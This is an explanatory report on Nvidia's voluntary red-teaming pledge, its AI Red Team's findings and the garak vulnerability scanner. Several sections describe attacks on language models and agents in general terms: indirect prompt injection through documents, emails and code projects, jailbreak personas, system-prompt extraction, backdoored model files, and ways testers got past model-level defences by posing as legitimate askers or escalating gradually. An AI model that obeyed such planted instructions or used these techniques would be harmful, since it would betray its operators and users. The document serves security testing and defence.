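# Nvidia's red-teaming pledge: the AI Red Team, the garak scanner and the outside assessments

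## What Nvidia promised in September 2023

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors most AI developers use to train and run their models. It also builds its own models, including the Nemotron family of language models, which anyone can download. On 12 September 2023, it agreed to voluntary AI safety commitments that the White House had drawn up with leading AI companies. The first commitment is to red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack its AI systems to find failures before real attackers or ordinary users do.

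Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to make the commitments, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, when the White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024.

The pledge has eight items. Besides red-teaming, the companies agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), reward outsiders who report flaws, and make AI-generated audio and images identifiable. They also agreed to publish their models' capabilities and limits, study societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. The version Nvidia joined, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, lightly revises the July document, but some of the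 changes make a large difference to a company in Nvidia's position.

### What the company told the public and the Senate

In a short post on Nvidia's blog, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, Finkle wrote that Nvidia had "announced support" for the commitments. He gave three examples of what they involve: testing products before deployment, guarding models against cyber and insider threats, and using AI on society's big problems. He did not mention outside testers or explain how Nvidia would organise the testing.

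On the same day, Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, testified before a Senate subcommittee that was working on AI legislation. He called the commitments "a solid start" and pointed to two safeguards (Dally, 2023, *Testimony of Bill Dally*). One was NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that developers put around a language model to keep its answers accurate, appropriate and secure. The other was internal guidance on assessing and managing the risks of Nvidia's models.

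Dally gave a fuller account when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked what steps Nvidia had taken and what it planned, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He described filters that block inappropriate prompts and intercept offensive output, guidance on the proper use of each in-house model, and cards that record a model's origin and training data. He said Nvidia also tested its models "very thoroughly", with tests that depended on the use. It checked some for bias, such as assuming that a doctor is a man. It checked BioNeMo, a variant he described as used in the medical profession, for the safety of its advice. He offered to supply a longer list.

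All of this was existing practice, and Dally named no new step that would follow from the commitments. He also did not mention red-teaming in his written testimony or spoken answers, although Nvidia already had an AI Red Team, an in-house group that attacks the company's AI systems. Most of what he described was quality control, such as checking a model's assumptions about doctors, which is useful but does not require anyone to act as an attacker.

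### Item 1 as six tests

The headline of item 1 commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. The paragraphs below it contain the working parts, which come down to six tests:

1. Internal red-teaming. The company's own people attack its models or systems.
2. External red-teaming. People from outside do so as well, and the programme draws on independent experts in the relevant fields.
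3. Risk areas. Testers give significant attention to five areas, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case": biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; tool use, including control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination.
4. Release coverage. The programme extends to every major public release of a new model within scope.
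5. Research. The company advances research on red-teaming and safety evaluation, and supports related work on interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) and on resistance to misuse.
6. Publication. The company discloses its red-teaming and safety procedures in its transparency reports. Item 6 of the commitments adds that these reports should include the results of adversarial testing.

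Most of this wording also appears in the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, but "where relevant" was added in September. In July, companies promised attention to all five areas without qualification. Under the September wording, a company could decide that a model meant for summarising documents, for example, raised no biological question and leave that area out. This is reasonable for a narrow model but harder to justify for a general-purpose language model, because its users decide what it is for. The September text did not require companies to record why they had skipped an area, so an outsider who finds no biological testing cannot tell whether the company judged it irrelevant or neglected it.

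Other terms are just as loose. A company could "draw on" independent experts by hiring one consultant or by opening its models to a full outside audit. Item 1 also sets no date by which testing must happen. The White House's September fact sheet said the testing would happen before release and would be done "in part" by independent experts, but item 1 includes only the expectation about experts.

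### Which models the pledge covers

Both versions limit which models the commitments cover, and the most important change in September was to that limit. The July version covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The September version changed the point of comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company" making the commitment.

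The two clauses had nearly the same effect for OpenAI in 2023, because its best model was at the industry frontier, but very different effects for Nvidia. Under the July wording, Nvidia could have kept releasing models without being required to red-team any of them, as long as a competitor had a stronger model on the market.

Nvidia's documents suggest that this is roughly what would have happened. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Nvidia's account of how it manages risks from advanced models, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) stated that the company had no frontier models under development. They defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which is close to the July test. Nvidia's later releases are much stronger but still trail the frontier. On the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) calls the model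 "frontier-scale" and compares it with six models from other developers. Ultra scores 70.7 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the other six score between 73.5 and 76.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scores 26.7 without tools, while the best of the group scores 37.7. Ultra leads on a few measures, such as avoiding invented answers, but it trails on so many tests that it is hard to call "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier.

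Only the September clause gives the pledge any real content for Nvidia, and it is ambiguous, starting with the word "current". If the baseline is Nvidia's best model on the day the company joined, nearly every serious language model it has released since is in scope. If the baseline moves with each better release, only a model that beats all of Nvidia's earlier ones is in scope. Suppose the company releases a large model in spring and a smaller, cheaper one in autumn. Both need red-teaming under a fixed baseline, but a moving one excludes the autumn model, even though more people may end up using it. If the smaller model came out first, both could be in scope under either reading. This is a practical problem for Nemotron, which comes in several sizes.

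The clause has no measure of power either. A model can be better at mathematics and worse at conversation than its predecessor, and the document gives no way to weigh one against the other, or to compare a language model with a video generator. It is also unclear when Nvidia has "produced" a model, because the company sometimes starts from another developer's work. Simkin and colleagues mention a content-safety model that Nvidia made by further training Meta's Llama Guard.

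The scope clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models", while the headline of item 1 refers to "models or systems". This could mean that Nvidia owes some red-teaming of all its AI systems and the full programme only for models in scope, though a stricter reading would apply the limit to everything. A moving baseline seems the more natural reading of "current", but the choice of baseline matters less for the biggest releases. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest Nemotron model at its release, is almost certainly in scope either way.

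### Security red-teaming and content red-teaming

Item 1 does not define red-teaming, but Nvidia did in a 2025 post on its developer site. *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes it as the systematic testing of AI models, and of systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that threaten the systems running or using those models. Nvidia divides this work into two parts.

Security red-teaming tests whether an attacker can compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model or the system around it, for example by stealing data, tampering with the system or taking it offline. Typical methods include extracting a model or its training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Nvidia wants people with a conventional security background for this work.

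Content red-teaming tests whether someone can manipulate a model into output that breaks its "behavior contract", meaning the explicit or implicit rules for what it should produce. Violations include bigoted text, instructions for unsafe or illegal acts, and unauthorised promises on the model owner's behalf. Nvidia expects ethicists, lawyers or other specialists to help judge how serious these findings are.

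Security testers and content testers can use the same trick, but they look for different harms. A security tester might show that a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant forward private files, while a content tester might show that patient questioning gets the same assistant to give dangerous biological advice.

Most of the five risk areas in item 1 call for content red-teaming. Biological, chemical and radiological risks concern what a model would tell a malicious user, and cyber capabilities largely do too. Bias is also about content. Tool use calls for both content and security red-teaming, since an attacker may hijack a model that can act on other systems. Self-replication fits neither definition well, because it concerns what the model can do, with or without an attacker. A company with an excellent security red team could therefore still leave much of item 1 undone.

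Nvidia also distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of prompts and count failures. Based on interviews with dozens of practitioners, the company describes red-teaming as manual, exploratory work in which automation mostly gives human testers leads. It argues that a poor benchmark score reveals weaknesses but a perfect one does not show that a model is secure, since developers can patch a model against public prompts. By that standard, automated test results alone are not enough to meet item 1.

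### No enforcement, and no clear end date

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about progress, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the signatories on their public disclosures. Companies faced no penalties for failure, and the September text set no deadlines for starting a red-teaming programme or reporting on one. Wang and colleagues also found the wording too vague to determine whether a company had done enough, so they had to write their own criteria.

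They acknowledge that voluntary measures have advantages, chiefly that companies can try different approaches while a field is young. Red-teaming was such a field in 2023, and item 1 calls it "an open area of scientific inquiry". But Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified alongside Dally, told the senators that ethical commitments are easy to make and a poor substitute for laws, because companies have no incentive to give up profit.

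The pledge has no fixed end date. The companies "intend" it to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the obvious candidate to replace them. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not explicitly require outside red-teaming. SB 53 overlaps only partly with item 1, so it is hard to call it "substantially the same" as the pledge. It deals with catastrophes such as AI-assisted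 weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, and does not cover bias. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers dropped a planned requirement for independent audits.

SB 53 may not even apply to Nvidia. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. To count as a large one, it also needs annual revenue above $500 million, which Nvidia passes many times over. Computing power is the difficulty. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in training at six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of training tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, and Nvidia pre-trained it on about 20 trillion tokens:

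6 × (55 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fifteenth of the threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count under the law, but they would have needed about fourteen times as much computing as pre-training for Ultra to reach the threshold, which is unlikely. On this estimate, Nvidia's largest Nemotron release of mid-2026 did not make the company a frontier developer in California.

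New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the law firm O'Melveny wrote that, like California's SB 53, it would reach only large developers of frontier models. The Illinois law also aims at large frontier developers. It is unclear whether either law covers Nvidia, and that may change with its next models. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia recruited eight AI companies in 2026 to develop open frontier models with it, and the work will feed into Nemotron 4. SB 53 counts a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so Nvidia could come under that law well before it releases such a model.

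## The AI Red Team and what it has published

Nvidia's AI Red Team is older than the pledge. In 2022 it ran a month-long hacking contest with the AI Village, a group that organises events at the DEF CON security conference. More than 3,000 people from over 70 countries entered, according to Nvidia's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*. The 22 challenges included corrupting a model's training data and working out whether a particular record was in it. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* (Pearce and Lucas, 2023), published on Nvidia's developer site on 14 June 2023, introduced the team to the public three months before Nvidia joined the pledge.

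The team mixes offensive security specialists, who break into systems, with data scientists. Will Pearce previously led the red team for a machine-learning group at Microsoft, according to Nvidia's profile page, *Will Pearce*. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, listed twelve people under a joint heading for the AI Red Team and the product security staff who work on AI. A year later, *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) listed ten people for the AI Red Team alone, eight of whom were on the earlier list. Neither list included Pearce. With only about ten people, the team has to choose its targets carefully, because Nvidia makes so many models and AI applications.

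### How the 2023 framework works

Pearce and Lucas set out a framework for deciding what to attack and which risks the results relate to. It starts with three classes of risk. Technical risk means that a flaw lets someone compromise a system. Reputational risk means that a model's behaviour reflects badly on Nvidia. Compliance risk means that a system breaks the rules, which could lead to fines or lost business. One incident can involve all three, as when a break-in exposes personal data, embarrasses the company and forces it to notify regulators.

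All three are risks to Nvidia. Pearce and Lucas cover harm to the public mainly under reputational risk, where they mention releasing a model with "a broad societal impact". Item 1 of the pledge instead starts with misuse, societal risks and national security.

The assessment itself has four phases:

| Phase | What testers look for | Who has the skills, according to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information an attacker could gather about the target | Offensive security teams |
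| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary software and network flaws | Offensive security teams |
| Model vulnerabilities | Ways to copy a model, fool it, corrupt it or recover its training data | Machine-learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Malicious uses, bias, and models that do not suit the setting they work in | Responsible AI teams |

Nvidia prefers to put security people and data scientists on the same or neighbouring teams, so that they learn about models and break-ins from each other.

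Testers can apply the phases anywhere in the life of a machine-learning system, which Pearce and Lucas divide into eight stages: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end of life. An attacker might poison a model during data collection, but the damage may appear only after deployment. Because each stage depends on the one before, a break-in at one can spread to the rest. Pearce and Lucas therefore recommend barriers between stages. For example, a company might let researchers use a convenient file format that can run hidden code, but ban it from production.

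Pearce and Lucas also offer seven scenarios for teams to discuss. In one, a company has left an online storage area open to the public, and someone has altered files there, including models already in use. They don't work through the scenario, but their framework suggests how testers would approach it. In reconnaissance, testers would establish how an outsider could find the storage area and what else was visible from it. In the technical phase, they would examine the faulty permissions and check whether opening an altered file could run an attacker's code. They would then examine the models, since an intruder could have swapped in a version with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Under harm and abuse, they would consider how that version might harm the people relying on it.

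The files in this scenario were produced during training, the danger arises in deployment, and monitoring should have caught the change. The technical risk is clear, but the reputational risk depends on whether customers used the altered models, and the compliance risk depends on what data the files contained. Pearce and Lucas also ask who is responsible for the models and whether those people would notice a change, which may be the most useful question in the exercise.

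Two of the other scenarios are about content or fairness. In one, a user keeps getting past a model's content filters, and in the other, a model works less well in some parts of the world. The framework therefore allowed for content red-teaming from the start, but most of what the team has published since is about security.

### Training, talks and a narrower focus

The team ran a two-day course on machine-learning security at Black Hat in 2023 (NVIDIA, 2023). Nvidia gave another in 2024 with the security company Dreadnode. According to NVIDIA (2024), students practised fooling image classifiers, extracting information about training data, poisoning models and injecting prompts. The company also offers a self-paced version. These courses teach skills that item 1 depends on, but they do not show how Nvidia tests its own products.

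In August 2023, thousands of hackers at DEF CON were due to test language models from several companies, including Nvidia's NeMo, according to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*. This was external red-teaming, but it took place a month before Nvidia joined the pledge, and a public event falls far short of a standing programme that covers every major release.

In his 2024 talk, Rich Harang, a security architect at Nvidia, said he had helped to test and secure "dozens of LLM systems" with the AI Red Team and product security. He concentrated on problems seen in deployed systems, especially those using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to a model's input. RAG makes answers more current, but anyone who can add a document may be able to influence what the model tells other users. In an interview before the talk, published in TechTarget's *Nvidia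 AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang named insecure plugins and this indirect form of prompt injection as two major threats, and proposed "old-fashioned application security" as the remedy.

In one of Harang's cases, a filter was meant to stop a model from discussing a secret project. An employee could guess the project's name and learn from a sudden refusal that the guess was right. Harang's solution was to keep the secret documents away from the model. Another application could let an attacker run code on its host computer, and his short-term remedy was to block the release.

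Harang said ethics, fairness and trustworthiness were important but fell outside what he meant by "security". He also said that jailbreaking, which he defined as making a model disobey its operator's instructions or guardrails, was not a security issue "unless you really squint hard". That limit is sensible for a security talk, but it excludes much of what item 1 covers, because jailbreaking is one of the main ways a malicious user would try to get dangerous biological or chemical advice.

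### Why Nvidia wants CVEs kept for software

The team made a similar argument about CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the numbered entries the software industry uses to track security flaws. In September 2025, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argued against assigning them to models.

Under CVE rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nvidia argues that a model file is a set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, so the model is still working as designed when an attacker fools it or extracts its training data. In its view, the fault lies with the application that gave the attacker too much access or did not check the output. The company compares this to a website that lets visitors send harmful commands to its database, where the website needs to be fixed. It adds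 that all models share these weaknesses, so a CVE for one model would give its users no information they could act on.

Nvidia allows one possible exception. A CVE might help if someone deliberately poisons a model in training and leaves a backdoor in a particular file, because users could identify that file and stop using it.

The argument works well for PandasAI, a data-analysis tool that Becca Lynch and Harang discussed in their 2025 talk. PandasAI ran model-written code on the host computer, a flaw that has a CVE and that developers can fix in the software. The claim that a number for one model would be useless is weaker, because models differ in how easily people can manipulate them. Nvidia acknowledged this in 2026 when it advised developers to use recent or frontier models because these can be more robust. A public record of one model's weaknesses could help a customer decide whether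 to replace that model.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) agrees that attacks such as poisoning and evasion fall outside the CVE system, but concludes that the industry needs to modernise how it shares information about vulnerabilities. The two positions are compatible, because customers still need some way to learn about model failures even if CVEs may be the wrong tool for most of them.

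### Flaws in applications and agents

In October 2025, NVIDIA published *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, in which the team named the three most significant flaws it had found in assessments of "dozens" of AI-powered applications. The team tests these applications before they go into production.

The first flaw, which Nvidia ranks among the most serious, was running model-written code without isolating it from the rest of the system. An application might do this to draw a chart, but an attacker who can steer the model can then take control of the application. The second was poor access control in RAG systems. Some let users read documents they should not see, often because the original permissions were wrong or the system's copy of them was out of date. Others let too many people add material, which attackers can exploit. The third was displaying links and images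 from a model's answer without checking them. Loading them can send private data to an attacker's server. Researchers had known about this flaw since mid-2023, and the team was still finding it more than two years later.

By then the team was also working on agents, AI systems that can take actions through tools. *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, an NVIDIA guide from February 2025, ranks systems by autonomy from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, one request produces one answer from one model. A level 1 system makes several model calls in a fixed order, and at level 2 a model can choose between paths at set points. At level 3 the model decides freely which tools to use and when to stop, so nobody can list every possible path in advance.

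Higher levels of autonomy make an agent harder to analyse, but Nvidia found that most of the risk comes from the agent's tools. A highly autonomous agent may be fairly safe if it cannot do anything sensitive, but one that can send email, buy things or move a robot needs much more care, particularly if it reads text from strangers. Nvidia suggests tracking where untrusted data goes and, once it has entered a task, blocking sensitive actions or asking a person to approve them.

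In 2025, Lynch and Harang demonstrated attacks on other companies' products, including Microsoft's Copilot and the coding tool Cursor. An attacker could plant instructions in material that an assistant would later read, such as an email or a public code project. Lynch and Harang advised developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and that an attacker can use anything visible to the model.

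The team then spent six months assessing agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described four failures that kept recurring in the agents it managed to exploit:

- **Access.** Agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. This was the most common failure.
- **Code execution.** Agents had tools that could run any command, which Nvidia considers the highest-impact risk.
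- **Network connections.** Nothing stopped agents from sending data out or opening a connection to an attacker.
- **Secrets.** Passwords and access keys were readable in places the agent could reach.

The developers' most common defence was to instruct the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking its inputs or outputs. The testers got past these defences on multiple systems by posing as people with a legitimate reason to ask, building up to a harmful request gradually, or hiding an attack inside a routine task.

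Strict network limits made the testers' attacks slower and less reliable, and agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. But no single control was enough. Even with outside connections blocked, the testers sometimes got an agent to reveal credentials in the chat. Nvidia concluded that developers must enforce the main controls outside the model, so that persuading the model cannot change them.

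### What the posts leave out

The October and July posts do not name any Nvidia products or give the exact number of systems tested or the share that failed. "Dozens" of applications with three common flaws could mean that nearly all failed or only a minority did. Readers cannot tell whether Nvidia's products are getting safer, or whether the team has tested a particular one.

Nvidia has good reasons to withhold some details. Naming an unpatched product would help attackers, and Harang said he had changed minor details of his examples for privacy or security. But Nvidia could publish totals and failure rates without exposing anyone, and it has given more detail elsewhere. Researchers from Nvidia and the security company Lakera studied a named product, Nvidia's AI-Q Research Assistant, and released more than 10,000 records of attack and defence runs, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA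 research shows how agentic AI fails under attack*. In their paper, *A Safety and Security Framework* (2025), they said they planned to release data on more of Nvidia's systems.

### An interview study of red-teamers

Item 1 also asks companies to advance research on red-teaming. One of the more substantial contributions from a member of Nvidia's AI Red Team is *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), published in PLOS One. It is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, including security professionals, academics, artists and hobbyists. Leon Derczynski works on the team, and his two co-authors were at universities.

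The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video, or about 57 minutes a person, and invited participants to demonstrate an attack. They labelled more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into themes using grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the evidence instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

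The study catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including disguising a request in code, role-play and gradual persuasion. Nvidia later drew on it for its own definition of red-teaming. The study cannot show how common or effective each technique is, and its sample was mostly male. Inie and colleagues also describe it as a snapshot, since many of the techniques no longer worked on popular models by publication.

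The research is still useful and covers getting models to produce forbidden output, which the team's posts mostly don't cover. Nvidia can take only partial credit for it under the pledge, because the interviews took place more than eight months before the company joined.

### The five risk areas

The AI Red Team's published work is strongest on tool use. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page listed 16 posts from December 2024 to July 2026, and at least nine are about agents. The team has explained how attackers hijack tools, tested real systems and given developers specific advice. It has published less on the control of physical systems, which item 1 also mentions.

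The team's cyber research is mostly about attacks on AI systems, while item 1 also covers the use of models to carry out attacks. Nvidia came closer to that in a Black Hat talk, announced in July 2026, on using a fine-tuned open model to attack AI agents. Bias and discrimination fall under harm and abuse in the 2023 framework, and the PLOS One study includes techniques for exposing bias, but none of the 16 titles mentions either.

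None of the titles mentions biological, chemical or radiological risks or self-replication, and the talks and posts described here report no tests of them. Nvidia may still have run such tests. A company may keep the results private because they could help someone cause harm, and Nvidia has a separate team that red-teams language models before release.

There are good reasons to test systems first. Nvidia sells the hardware and software on which other companies run AI, so advice about permissions or isolation can protect customers whichever model they choose. The flaws are also common and can do serious damage, and developers know how to fix most of them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this approach too. Its July post recommends its own product, OpenShell, as one way to isolate agents, and in September 2026 the company and over 100 partners launched a safety platform built around isolation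 and hardware monitoring (Daws, 2026, *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform*). But limiting access and isolating risky code are standard security practice, so the advice is probably sound even though Nvidia profits from it.

This case does not cover everything in item 1. In its guide to autonomy, Nvidia wrote that misinformation is the main risk from a manipulated model without sensitive tools. That may be true of a customer-service chatbot, but if a general-purpose model gives someone workable help with a biological weapon, the text is dangerous on its own. Controls outside the model also help little once someone downloads Nemotron and runs it without them. Only the safeguards Nvidia trained into the model remain, and a determined user may be able to remove them. For these risks, Nvidia therefore has to test the model as well as the systems around it.

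## garak: how the scanner works and how reliable it is

Nvidia also maintains garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), an open-source program that sends a language model hundreds or thousands of test prompts and scores the replies. Most of the AI Red Team's published work is about the systems around a model, but garak mainly tests what the model itself produces, including toxic text, false claims and malware.

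### How garak came to Nvidia

Leon Derczynski, an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen and a co-author of the interview study of red-teamers, began garak outside Nvidia in spring 2023. He built it during a sabbatical, according to the university's *ITU researcher develops software to secure Large Language Models*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the code repository to 10 May. The first version came out on 13 June, three months before Nvidia joined the pledge. By early July, garak could test for data theft through formatted text, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Garak*.

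Garak's first licence was the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. By June 2024 Derczynski had switched to Apache 2.0, which lets companies build garak into their products without publishing their own code.

He had also joined Nvidia by then. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the tool, lists Nvidia as his first affiliation. In August, DEF CON's *Garak*, the listing for a conference demonstration, gave his job as principal research scientist in LLM security at Nvidia but still linked to the code on his personal account. The change log for version 0.10.0, reproduced by Safety CLI, also linked there, and piwheels' *garak* dates that version to 31 October. By 12 December the code was on Nvidia's account, and the project's guide, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, included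 instructions for existing users to update their links. The code therefore moved around November, at least four months after Nvidia hired garak's creator.

Nvidia cannot claim to have created garak in response to the pledge, but its staff have led the work since. Leon Derczynski runs the project with the team behind NeMo Guardrails, according to his Nvidia profile page.

### What happens during a scan

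Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that security testers use to explore a network by sending it packets of data and analysing the responses. A garak scan has six parts:

1. **Generator.** This connects garak to the target, which can be a model on the user's own computer, a commercial service or a complete application. The name is confusing, because the generator produces the replies and not the attacks.
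2. **Probe.** Each probe sends prompts aimed at one kind of failure.
3. **Buff.** This optional step alters the prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing, translating or encoding them.
4. **Detector.** A detector examines each reply for the failure that the probe was trying to cause.
5. **Harness.** This runs the whole process. By default it takes one probe at a time and looks up which detectors that probe needs.
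6. **Report.** garak saves every prompt, reply and verdict, keeps a separate log of the failures, and produces a summary that people can read in a browser.

According to the current edition of NVIDIA's guide, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak normally collects five replies to each prompt. If a detector flags any of them, the model fails that test. garak then reports the failure rate, which researchers usually call the attack success rate.

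Suppose a probe sends each of 100 prompts five times and the detector flags 10 of the 500 replies. The report shows a fail, with 490 of 500 replies acceptable and a failure rate of 2%. Those ten failures could come from two prompts that work every time or from ten prompts that each work once. The first case is more useful to an attacker, but the rate is the same, so a tester has to read the log to tell them apart.

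In December 2024 the default was ten replies per prompt. Halving that to five makes scans use less computing power but more likely to miss rare failures. If a prompt causes a failure 2% of the time, ten replies have about an 18% chance of including one, and five have about a 10% chance.

A low failure rate can also mean that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The guide compares an older GPT-3 model with ChatGPT on prompts that hide instructions in an encoding. ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model failed on only two encodings, probably because it could not decode the instructions in the others.

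### What the probes look for

The first version of the guide on Nvidia's account described garak as a test of language models. The current one describes it as a test of applications that use them, and counts more than 190 probes. It groups its examples as follows:

| Group | Failures the probes look for |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The model abandons its rules |
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions planted in its input |
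| Data leakage | The model reveals training data or its operator's hidden instructions |
| Harmful content | The model produces slurs, toxic text or malware |
| Misinformation and hallucination | The model supports false claims or recommends software that does not exist |
| Attacks on downstream systems | The model's output attacks the software that displays or runs it |
| Agents and multimodal | An attacker misuses an agent's tools, or attacks through images or sound |

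Garak's probes cover parts of three of the five risk areas in item 1 of the pledge: cyber capabilities, tool use and societal risks. The malware probes, for instance, test whether a model will help an attacker, a subject on which the AI Red Team has published little. No group of probes specifically tests for biological, chemical or radiological risks, or for self-replication. One set asks questions that a responsible model should refuse to answer, and some may touch on dangerous science, but a few refusals would be weak evidence of whether a model could help an expert build a weapon.

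The simplest probes send a fixed list of prompts. This gives every model the same test, but developers can train a model to pass it. Other probes assemble their prompts from parts during the scan, and adaptive probes base each new prompt on the target's last reply.

Derczynski and colleagues built an early adaptive probe by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had led a chatbot into toxic language. They had it talk to seven models. A classifier judged 26.7% of replies from OPT 6.7B to be toxic, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5. The samples were small. The paper describes ten conversations per model in one place and twenty in another, each with five replies, so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed by about two replies at most.

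The attacking model's training data was also stale, because its conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset that developers had already used to make their models safer. To get around this, garak can save its successful attacks and use them to retrain the attacking model.

Version 0.15.0, released in 2026, added a probe that attacks over a multi-turn conversation, one that tests the tools available to an agent, and one that tries to extract a system's hidden instructions, according to Cankurt's guide *Garak*, updated that May. Derczynski and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024 that garak did not cover problems in the wider system, such as code execution or poor access controls. The agent probe starts to fill that gap. As of early December 2026, the latest release was version 0.18.0.

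### How garak decides that an attack worked

Scanning thousands of replies is useful only if software can judge them, and Derczynski and colleagues call judging them automatically "a severely challenging open problem". garak uses two main kinds of detector for this.

Keyword detectors look for particular words or phrases. For example, some jailbreaks involve prompting a model to adopt a persona without rules, and the detector checks whether the reply contains the persona's name. This check is fast, and anyone can see why a reply failed. But the detector recognises only the signs its author thought of, so it may miss a harmful answer in unexpected wording. It may also flag a refusal that repeats the keyword.

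Classifier detectors are small machine-learning models trained to recognise a type of text, such as toxic language or a refusal. They can handle new wording, but their results are harder to explain and depend on their training examples. In the GPT-2 experiment, the classifier gave each reply a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and replies above 0.5 counted as toxic, so a different cutoff would have changed every rate.

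Some failures are easier to check, such as a model recommending a software package that does not exist. garak can look up the name in the public package index. Invented names are a risk because an attacker could register one and fill the package with malicious code. The detector does not have to interpret the model's tone or intentions, so its result should be more reliable than a judgement about toxicity.

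### The Fujitsu comparison

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tested how often such verdicts are right. The researchers, all at Fujitsu, compared garak with three other scanners: Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran each scanner on Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, then checked the scanners' judgements by labelling 1,045 attacks and replies by hand, 350 of them for garak. They used a build of garak version 0.9.0.14, which dates from July 2024, so their figures are not error rates for today's garak.

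garak had the widest coverage. It supplied 3,947 of the roughly 5,500 prompts and covered four of the five attack categories, while each of its rivals covered two. But 2,852 of its prompts belonged to a single category, "context and continuation", which includes tests of whether a model will complete a slur.

garak's detectors were much less impressive. Brokman and colleagues reported a margin of error of up to 26% for the scanner, which they equated with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. In one of their examples, a model adopted the persona specified in a jailbreak prompt, but garak counted the reply as safe because the detector required a colon after the persona's name.

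For the 802 jailbreak prompts, the results look like this if the margin means percentage points above or below the reported rate:

| Target | Reported success rate | Margin | Implied number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 17.2 points | 448 to 723 |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 16.3 points | 342 to 604 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 16.8 points | 306 to 576 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 10.7 points | 227 to 399 |

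For Llama 3 8B, a 39% success rate means about 313 prompts succeeded. A margin of 10.7 points either way gives a range of 28.3% to 49.7%, or 227 to 399 prompts. On these figures, Command R was easier to jailbreak than Llama, because their ranges do not overlap. The ranges for Mistral Small and GPT-4o overlap too much to rank the two models from this scan.

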